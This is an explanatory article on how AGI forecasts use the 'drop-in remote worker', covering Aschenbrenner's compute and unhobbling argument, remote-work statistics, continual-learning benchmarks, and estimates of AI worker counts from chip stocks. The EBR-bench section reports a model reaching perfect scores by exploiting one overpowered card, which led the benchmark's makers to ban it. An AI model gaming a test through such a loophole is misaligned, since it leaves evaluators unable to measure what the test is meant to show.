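# The automated remote worker in AGI timeline scenarios and takeoff models

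## What the automated remote worker stands for in AGI forecasts

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a remote employee's job without the employer redesigning the work around it. Remote work means work that can be done entirely through a computer and an internet connection. The employer gives the system an account on the company's software, lets it read the relevant documents, assigns it a project, and gets back what a person working from home would have delivered. Today's models can't yet do this, at least by one test. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried six of them on the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

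Several of the most widely read forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, rely on an imagined automated remote worker. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI employee, gives the fullest early description. Its agent joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, and can work alone for the equivalent of several weeks to finish a large project. The phrase has since spread to policy writing, including a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour.

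### Why forecasters chose a remote worker

Using the remote worker as the benchmark for AGI means a forecaster does not have to predict progress in robotics. An Epoch AI essay on the economics of automating remote work begins by contrasting capable virtual assistants, which are already common, with robots that can clean an ordinary suburban house, which still look years away. If that gap lasts, AI could take over a large share of desk work before it automates much physical work. Aschenbrenner also allows that robotics may take longer, and his date for AGI does not depend on it.

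A remote employee also has a salary, so a forecast can measure an AI's value in dollars, which exam scores don't provide. If an AI does everything that a bookkeeper on $60,000 a year does and costs $6,000 to run, its value to the employer is clear without a theory of intelligence. But a salary pays for the whole job, including tasks missing from the job description, so an AI that does the bookkeeping but cannot chase a missing invoice does not replace the full $60,000 of work.

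The automated remote worker can also be copied. Training 100 million new human hires would be very hard, as Aschenbrenner points out, whereas a company could teach one AI worker and replicate it. This sets the automated remote worker apart from a good employee, and the forecasts rely heavily on it.

### Finish line, unit of labour, step toward AI research

Forecasters use the remote worker in three ways, which are easy to run together.

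Some forecasts use the automated remote worker as the end point of a timeline. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", by which he meant systems able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, or all jobs that can be done remotely. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put his median at about 20 years until the full automation of remote work. These dates are nearly two decades apart, but they may not refer to the same event, because Aschenbrenner also defines AGI more narrowly in the same chapter, as an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. An AI might master that one remote occupation well before it could do others, such as running a payroll department, or some time after, so anyone comparing his date with another forecaster's has to check which definition it uses.

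Forecasters also use the remote worker as a unit for counting AI labour. They take a stock of chips, estimate how much AI output the chips can produce, and divide by the output of one person. Aschenbrenner estimates this way that the chips he expected to exist in 2027 could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company named OpenBrain, equates 200,000 copies of one model with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the chips on order and under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. These counts only make sense for tasks that the AI can do, because adding more workers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

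Finally, the remote worker is a step toward AI that does AI research. In Aschenbrenner's account, an AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of ideas, writes experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. All of this work happens on a computer. The company that built a good enough remote worker could therefore be the first to use it, and the remote worker would start to improve itself.

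These events need not come in a fixed order. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that does all its coding by March 2027 and keeps it in-house. The July section, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", describes the company's release of a smaller model at a tenth of the price. In this scenario, the remote worker that the public can hire is a by-product of AI research that is already largely automated, and that research does not depend on it.

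### From chips to faster research

One chain of reasoning connects the three uses. It starts from computing power, or compute, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. According to Aschenbrenner, who relies on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

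Training a model uses compute, and so does inference, which means running the finished model each time somebody gives it work. Largely the same chips can do both. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the resources used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

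Better algorithms have an effect like that of more chips, so forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a new training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations. The new run is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method, so effective compute has grown ninefold while actual compute has tripled. These figures are invented, but they are close to the trends that Aschenbrenner extrapolates, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow a little more than threefold a year.

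With these terms the chain runs as follows:

1. More compute. Companies buy chips and improve algorithms, so effective compute keeps growing.
2. A capable model. Models with more effective compute behind them do better on cognitive tasks, regularly enough for forecasters to extrapolate.
3. A general worker. Given memory, the use of a computer and the ability to keep at a long project (changes that Aschenbrenner groups under the word "unhobbling"), the model goes from answering questions to holding down a job.
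4. Many copies. The available chips run the worker in very large numbers.
5. Faster AI research. The copies look for better algorithms, which raises effective compute and leads back to the first step.

Aschenbrenner emphasizes growth in effective compute. He estimates how many times it will multiply by ten and derives the rest of his forecast from that number. *AI 2027* emphasizes the automation of AI research, and in its scenario OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at that work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* emphasizes a general worker that companies deploy across the whole economy, and considers an explosion driven by research software alone unlikely.

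The disagreement is substantive because some steps in the chain could fail while others hold. If AI research depends mainly on scarce chips for experiments, the fifth step would yield little, but the first four would still supply an enormous new workforce. Epoch AI's researchers expect roughly this future, and they think AI will take over much ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. If models instead become superb at research but stay mediocre at everything else, the third step would not hold for remote work in general, but the fifth might still happen.

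The step from capable model to general worker is perhaps the least secure part of these forecasts. *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts blog post on the assumptions behind AI 2027, gives the example of radiology, where models had long outperformed the average radiologist on a range of image-reading tasks but were still not ready to do a radiologist's job. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues that large coding projects require judgement, such as deciding how to approach a problem or noticing that an approach is failing, and he expects models that learn this judgement from coding to apply it elsewhere. Whether it carries over is an empirical question. The post adds that even software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so an AI that did all the coding would still not be doing the whole of even one remote job. It also questions whether AI can become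 good at many kinds of work inside a laboratory. For instance, Waymo's self-driving cars began honking at one another at night in a San Francisco parking lot, a fault discovered only because the cars were in real use.

### How much work is remote

The pandemic led economists to measure remote work before AI forecasters needed the figure. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) reviewed nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a database of job descriptions and worker surveys sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out any occupation that met even one of 15 conditions, for example that most of its workers are outdoors every day, or that handling objects is very important to it. After weighting the remaining occupations by number of workers, they estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done at home. These jobs pay more on average than the rest and account for 46%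 of all wages.

Dingel and Neiman describe the 37% as an upper bound because their conditions exclude jobs that are impossible to do from home, but not those that are merely difficult. They count 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, when so many schools were teaching online. Counting teachers as unable to work from home would lower the total by about six percentage points. In 2018, before the pandemic, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

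Estimates for other countries depend just as much on who judges. Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021), in *Who and how many can work from home?*, paid online workers to read descriptions of occupational tasks and judge whether a person could do them at home, and estimated that about 38% of Norwegian jobs could be done there. For Germany, *Working from home for good?* reports about 25% from a survey of employers, while earlier estimates using other methods were 29%, 37% and 56%. Employers may well have left out people who could do only a few of their tasks at home, since having them work there would make little business sense.

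The Epoch AI essay used the same American database, O*NET, but to see what AI agents with control of a computer might soon automate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labeled every task as remote or not, and the author checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks were labeled remote, but only about 13% of occupations had their five most important tasks all labeled remote. Counting only the top three raised that share to at most 18%.

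By one count 37% of jobs are remote, and by the other 13% of occupations are, though both use the same database. Epoch AI attributes the difference to lower standards during the pandemic. In 2020 a video lesson counted as teaching and a telephone call counted as a medical appointment, whereas a study of what AI can take over has to consider the job as people normally do it. This is plausible, but the tests are also built differently. Dingel and Neiman count jobs, so a common occupation weighs more than a rare one, while the 13% is a share of occupations. The top-five test is also harsh, since an occupation fails if even one of the five tasks is done in person.

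Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were spread at random, the chance that all of an occupation's top five tasks were remote would be 0.34⁵, or about one in 200, but the actual figure is 13%. But if occupations have roughly equal numbers of tasks, the fully remote 13% can hold at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, so most remote tasks belong to people who also have to be somewhere in person.

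Whether "automating remote work" means automating tasks or whole jobs makes a large difference to the threshold. A shop manager, for example, does some remote work, such as drawing up the rota and writing to suppliers, but also walks the floor and deals with customers. An AI that could do every remote task in the economy would take over part of the manager's week without eliminating the job. AI could therefore cross a threshold based on tasks while many people kept their jobs, doing the work that remained. A threshold based on whole jobs covers fewer occupations, but the AI has to manage everything in them, including the handovers between tasks.

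The drop-in remote worker fits the second reading, about whole jobs, but most of the evidence concerns the first, about tasks, because tasks are much easier to test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks that measure AI on economically valuable digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the test tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and they think even high scores would not imply that AI could automate a digital profession end to end. The forecasts differ in the same way. Aschenbrenner refers to all jobs that people could do remotely, while Epoch AI's estimate of economic growth starts from the 34% of tasks.

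## From chat assistant to drop-in worker: the unhobbling argument

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that extending existing trends is enough to forecast AGI by 2027. His argument has three inputs: physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling, his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He quantifies the first two and adds them up, but he doesn't quantify unhobbling, which the argument relies on to turn a chatbot into an employee.

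### Adding up the orders of magnitude

The compute used to train leading AI models has grown by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for a decade and a half, mostly because companies spent more and bought chips specialized for AI. An OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), and four years of growth at that rate multiplies compute by a hundred. Algorithms have improved at about the same rate. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance fell by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years of better algorithms therefore have about the same effect as multiplying compute by another hundred.

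The outer columns below give the ranges in *Situational Awareness*, and the middle one simply multiplies the yearly trends by four.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Four years at trend | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
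| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | no figure | chatbot to drop-in remote worker |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is a gain of five OOMs in four years, a factor of 100,000, whereas two trends of half an OOM a year add up to four, a factor of 10,000. He expects two OOMs from algorithms, so the other three have to come from compute. He calls two OOMs of compute very likely and three merely plausible, because three would take a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more. He also promises another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was at least 4.5 OOMs, so the next jump would be somewhat smaller than that if growth only kept to the long-run trend. The earlier jump was so large partly because GPT-3 used a hundred times the compute of GPT-2 after only a year, a catch-up that he describes as unusual.

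GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, and Aschenbrenner compares it to a preschooler. GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student, did better than most high-school students on their own exams. He reasons that another jump of that size should lead to models that match PhDs and other experts. He admits that the comparison with people is flawed. School ages are not a scale with equal steps, and he infers how much ability the next five OOMs will add from how much the earlier ones added, since the arithmetic doesn't determine it. The scaling evidence does support his claim that models get better fairly predictably as effective compute grows, but it doesn't show which jobs a given improvement will let them do.

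Outsiders can check the inputs only roughly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.4 OOMs a year. This is near his trend, but it covers the whole industry's chips rather than a single training run. On software, Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year for three years, or more than one OOM a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins, so better algorithms probably account for only part of the decline.

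Aschenbrenner gives more space to a shortage of training data than to anything else that could break the trends. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public archive of the web came to about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the benefit fades to nothing after about 16 passes. He argues that laboratories will find ways for models to learn more from less data, for instance by generating their own training material or practising on problems and getting feedback. He cites AlphaGo as a precedent, since it first imitated expert Go players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He still sees a real chance that progress will stall.

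In October 2026 Stewart wrote that the upward trend on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities was continuing unabated. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives some idea of how developers got around the shortage of training data. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study of training datasets and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and created synthetic text.

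Even someone unsure about all this might expect AGI soon if they follow Aschenbrenner's argument that people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten OOMs. If the industry gets through five of them in four years, the forecaster should give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in those four years. Aschenbrenner expects the pace to slow sharply after the early 2030s, when spending on chips approaches the most the economy can afford and specialized chips have delivered their one-time gains. The result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next twenty OOMs, the chance for the same four years falls to 25%.

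### The three missing abilities

Unhobbling had already produced measurable gains by 2024. Aschenbrenner estimated that chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before answering, improved performance on mathematics as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute would. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% inside Devin, a program that ran it as an agent. METR, an organization that evaluates models, raised a GPT-4 base model's score on its agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40% through further training and better tools. Aschenbrenner thought three more changes of this kind would produce something like the drop-in remote worker.

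The first was the context of a job. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or spoken to anyone on the team. He expected the fix to be a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so that a company could show the model everything a new colleague would read. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a million-token window in 2024, and models have since become very good at finding things in texts that long. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving eight hidden items from texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. A model can therefore read the files, but a new hire also learns from doing the work and being corrected, and a longer window alone adds little to that.

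The second missing ability was thinking for a long time. Aschenbrenner assumed a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. In 2024 models could use only a few hundred tokens coherently, the equivalent of a few minutes. He thought a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach them to plan, notice mistakes and backtrack. If models could use millions of tokens, they could work on a problem for the equivalent of months. To estimate the benefit, he used a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. If language models behaved the same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three orders of magnitude more training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

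This prediction has held up well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recounts that a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that carry a million-dollar reward. Unlike a months-long office project, though, a mathematics problem can be solved with only what is on the page or in the published literature, and a proof is either right or wrong.

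The third was using a computer. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person shut in a box who could only exchange text messages. Aschenbrenner considered this the most straightforward of the three, and expected models that could handle images to learn to operate a computer as people do, including joining video calls and using a company's own software. Models can now operate ordinary software, but they are slow and often fail. OSWorld 2.0, a common test, consists of 108 long computer workflows. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI, a data company that publishes a leaderboard for the same test, counts each workflow only as passed or failed, and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 44%.

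Developers built all three abilities, largely by the methods he expected, with a year left in his forecast. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that together they do not yet make a drop-in remote worker. Perhaps the three abilities only need to become more reliable, or perhaps the list was missing a fourth.

### Would the economic impact be sudden?

Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in remote worker to reach the economy with a kind of "sonic boom". Earlier models take a lot of tedious work to use, because companies have to change their procedures and build software around them, while the drop-in remote worker needs almost none of this. He thought it plausible that the integration work would take longer than the unhobbling. Most companies would then still be fitting in weaker models when the worker arrived, and the value they get from AI could jump in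 a "somewhat discontinuous" way. This could happen even if no company deliberately waited. Some might wait anyway, if they expect next year's model to make this year's integration pointless, which would make the jump larger.

Even if both premises hold, the jump covers only the jobs that the worker can do on arrival. Suppose remote work consists of 100 occupations of equal value, and each goes from no automation to full automation overnight. If one model crosses the threshold for all 100 in the same month, the boom occurs across the whole economy. If the occupations cross it evenly over ten years, about ten are automated each year, and total automation rises fairly steadily despite the sudden change within each occupation. Aschenbrenner's scenario produces an economy-wide boom because companies drop the worker into all the remote jobs together, which assumes that the last missing ability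 arrives for all of them at about the same time. The easy integration he describes does not establish this. He also weakens the assumption by allowing elsewhere that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

The evidence so far suggests that companies did not hold back from using weaker models. In October 2026 Stewart put annualized revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, nearly all of it earned before anyone could buy a drop-in remote worker. This doesn't rule out a later jump, since Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to grow quickly in the meantime and said only that companies would not have got the full value out of the weaker models. But if a company has already rebuilt its customer service around one of these models, it has already made part of the gain, and the later jump will be smaller.

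The argument would be stronger if the last missing ability were one that nearly every job requires. An accountant and a paralegal know different things, but both become useful by learning how a particular office works. The first model able to learn this way might make many jobs automatable at once.

### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection to short timelines was that models lack this kind of learning, which researchers call continual learning. He had argued since about mid-2025 that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the notes for an interview on the Limitless Podcast.

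The objection concerns what happens after onboarding. A new bookkeeper who misfiles a supplier's invoices will stop after two or three corrections, but a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh will keep making the mistake. The user can add a line to the model's instructions, but first has to notice the error, work out its cause and put the fix into words. Over a year, a human employee learns hundreds of such things, many of which nobody writes down. This would explain why a model can pass difficult exams and still be a poor replacement for an average office worker.

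Aschenbrenner saw part of the problem and described it in a footnote. A person who studies a textbook turns short-term memory into lasting skill through practice, but developers had no equivalent way to move what a model picks up from its context into its weights, the numbers fixed in training. He expected synthetic data and reinforcement learning to help, but this is only a partial answer because both are applied in the laboratory, not on the job.

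For a long time nobody could measure the ability well. In June 2026, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reported that no high-quality benchmark for it existed, and proposed one. In July Epoch AI followed with EBR-bench, in which a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. The game suits this purpose because few people know it, so a model is unlikely to have memorized it in training, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor image recognition is not much of a handicap. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. The model gets the rulebook, a card lookup and a directory for notes. It is also told that only its last playthroughs will count, so it can use the others to experiment.

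The first results favoured Patel's objection. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that one expert human completed. Newer models beat older ones because their scores started higher, not because they learned faster.

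The models made quite basic mistakes. A player loses cards to "fatigue" and the day ends when the deck runs out, so avoiding fatigue gives a player more turns. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than eight rounds, while random play lost 3.5 and lasted about five. The models also kept choosing similar decks, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave them a guide with an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

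These results lasted about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a better measure of learning that the group introduced at the end of July:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a long run − best of two playthroughs in a run of only two

The subtraction removes whatever the model can do from the start. In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting by playing ten times instead of two, and other leading models had gained two or three. Five out of 21 is a real improvement, though ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. The gains came from the models' own notes, with no change to their weights.

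In October, Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI and a colleague reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best of the people Epoch AI had paid to play that summer had used the same card. Epoch AI called the approach legitimate but banned the card because it let players skip most of the strategy the game was supposed to test. Leading models now beat the typical human participant on average and occasionally match the best.

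It is unclear how much this settles. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that the benchmark might measure continual learning but gave models a poor chance to demonstrate it. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditor wanted Epoch AI to make agents clean up their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considered keeping good notes part of the ability being tested, but it accepted that the benchmark probably doesn't find the upper limit of that ability.

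Another set of unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3, supports the auditor's point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. Willison notes that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. How much a model appears to learn therefore depends a good deal on what the software lets it remember. An employer may not care whether a lesson is stored in the model's weights or in a file, as long as the model stops making the same mistake. But most jobs, unlike a board game, don't provide a score after every attempt.

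### Patel's change of forecast

In November 2026 Patel shortened his timeline. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay on mathematics, he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because models had improved so fast at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved hundreds of open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs but showed little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. He then argued that this ability is more useful in AI research than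 in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value one good theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know which changes make training cheaper or a model smarter, and a system can find those changes by trying thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that work.

Responding to the essay, Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. EBR-bench is similar to the second, and its history partly supports Wu, since Epoch AI had to change the rules within three months to keep the score meaningful. Predicting unseen text is harder to exploit in this way, and it has guided the training of language models for years.

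Patel has not withdrawn his original objection. In late November he said that models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He now thinks this weakness matters less, because a model that can't learn an ordinary job can still be good at AI research, and that research would then produce models that can learn one. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, when he wrote that automating AI research would be enough. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects that progress to produce a model that can be his video editor.

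## Counting AI workers from a stock of chips

Aschenbrenner and Patel both expect automated researchers to speed up AI progress, and how many there can be depends on how many the available chips can run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor, who wrote *Counting AGIs* for a course on AI governance in 2024, state the usual method as a single division:

number of AI workers = available compute ÷ compute needed per worker

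Outsiders can estimate the available compute fairly well, because company disclosures contain some evidence of chip purchases and power use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 has an upper end less than twice its lower end. The compute needed per worker is much harder to estimate. Nobody has built the worker yet, so forecasters have to use a proxy, and the choice of proxy can change the number of workers estimated for the same chips by a factor of a few thousand.

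### What counts as one worker

The human brain's computing power is one possible stand-in for what an AI worker would need. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second, so on this measure one chip at full speed could run two workers. Carlsmith added that the AI would also need the right software, which might be very hard to create. His figure is therefore an estimate of what an AI might need in principle, and the AI that companies build could need much more or much less. Erdil has used the same kind of conversion to forecast when AI compute will pass that of human brains.

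In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. If training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. At about 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year, that is roughly 300 million years of work, or several hundred million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky compares that with a world working-age population of about five billion.

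The result is an amount of work, and converting it to a headcount requires an assumption about how long the copies run. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Karnofsky took both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the needs of advanced AI by comparison with biology, including the brain. He chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.

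Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for a real model, as Stewart Hunter and Taylor recount. He assumed that GPT-4's training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips delivering 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He estimated that GPT-4 uses about 10¹² FLOP to produce one token, so those chips could produce three million tokens a second. He counted ten tokens a second as one person's output and arrived at 300,000 copies.

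Davidson's last step requires a human speed in tokens, and estimates differ. Davidson uses ten tokens a second, or 600 a minute, which is six times Aschenbrenner's 100. Stewart Hunter and Taylor also considered average typing and reading speeds, 52 and 238 words a minute. They estimated that ChatGPT was producing about nine million tokens a second in 2024, which equals the output of nearly eight million people at typing speed or 900,000 at Davidson's rate. All of these conversions assume that a token from the model accomplishes as much as a token of human thought.

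Forecasters can avoid assuming how fast people think by counting the tokens a model uses to complete a task. If it uses 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, then an hour of that person's labour is equivalent to 500,000 tokens. This approach has the best evidence, but it only covers tasks that the model can finish and that someone has timed people doing.

### OpenAI's chips in October 2025

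Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used both token methods on the same chips in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a piece for Epoch AI that they call a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. They define a digital worker as the amount of AI output equal to one person's output on the tasks that the AI can do.

Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with 44% of them, or 480,000, running models for users. At peak, these could do about 8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. But chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5–30% of their peak, which leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

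The next step is to turn FLOP into tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch AI guessed that between 50 and 300 billion of the model's parameters (its weights) take part in producing each token. Producing a token takes two operations for each of these parameters, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips can produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI checked this against usage, extrapolating from earlier figures that ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the model through their own software might add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so Epoch AI's figure is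 at least plausible.

A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

For the task method, Epoch AI took software tasks from METR. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

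Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is much closer to the task method's estimate than to the other method's, whereas an even (geometric) average of the two would be about 25 million. Epoch AI kept both methods because the exchange rate between human and AI tokens varies widely with the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a human translator's thinking time.

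The brain figure gives a much smaller workforce. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and dividing 10²⁵ FLOP by that gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. The published abstract refers to "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may come from an earlier, higher count.

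A 70-fold gap still needs explaining. If GPT-5 produces tokens at the speed of human thought, about eight a second, it uses between one and five trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than the brain estimate. This may partly be because its tokens accomplish less. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same hours. The rest of the gap could mean that GPT-5 needs less computation than a brain for these tasks, or that the brain estimate is too high.

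The table shows how much the estimated number of AI workers depends on the denominator. Every row uses the same chips, and the last row uses Aschenbrenner's slower thinking speed in Epoch AI's calculation.

| What one worker needs | Amount per day | Workers on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |
| Eight one-hour software tasks by GPT-5 | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
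| Eight hours of thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight hours of thought at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 tokens | 400 million |

Milkweed's *Compute as People* reaches a similar estimate using prices. In a METR study, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 cost about twice that, so half an hour on an H100 was equivalent to an hour of expert work on tasks that models could already do. At this rate, OpenAI's 480,000 chips could do the work of 960,000 people at any moment. Because the chips run 24 hours a day and people work eight, this is equivalent to 2.9 million workers, near the bottom of the range Epoch AI derived from METR's tasks.

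Milkweed applied the rate to the whole world. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 came to about four million H100 equivalents, enough to run eight million AI workers at once, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. Milkweed concluded that even an AI able to do every office task could add only about 1% to that workforce. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so counting nights and weekends would raise the figure to about 3%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

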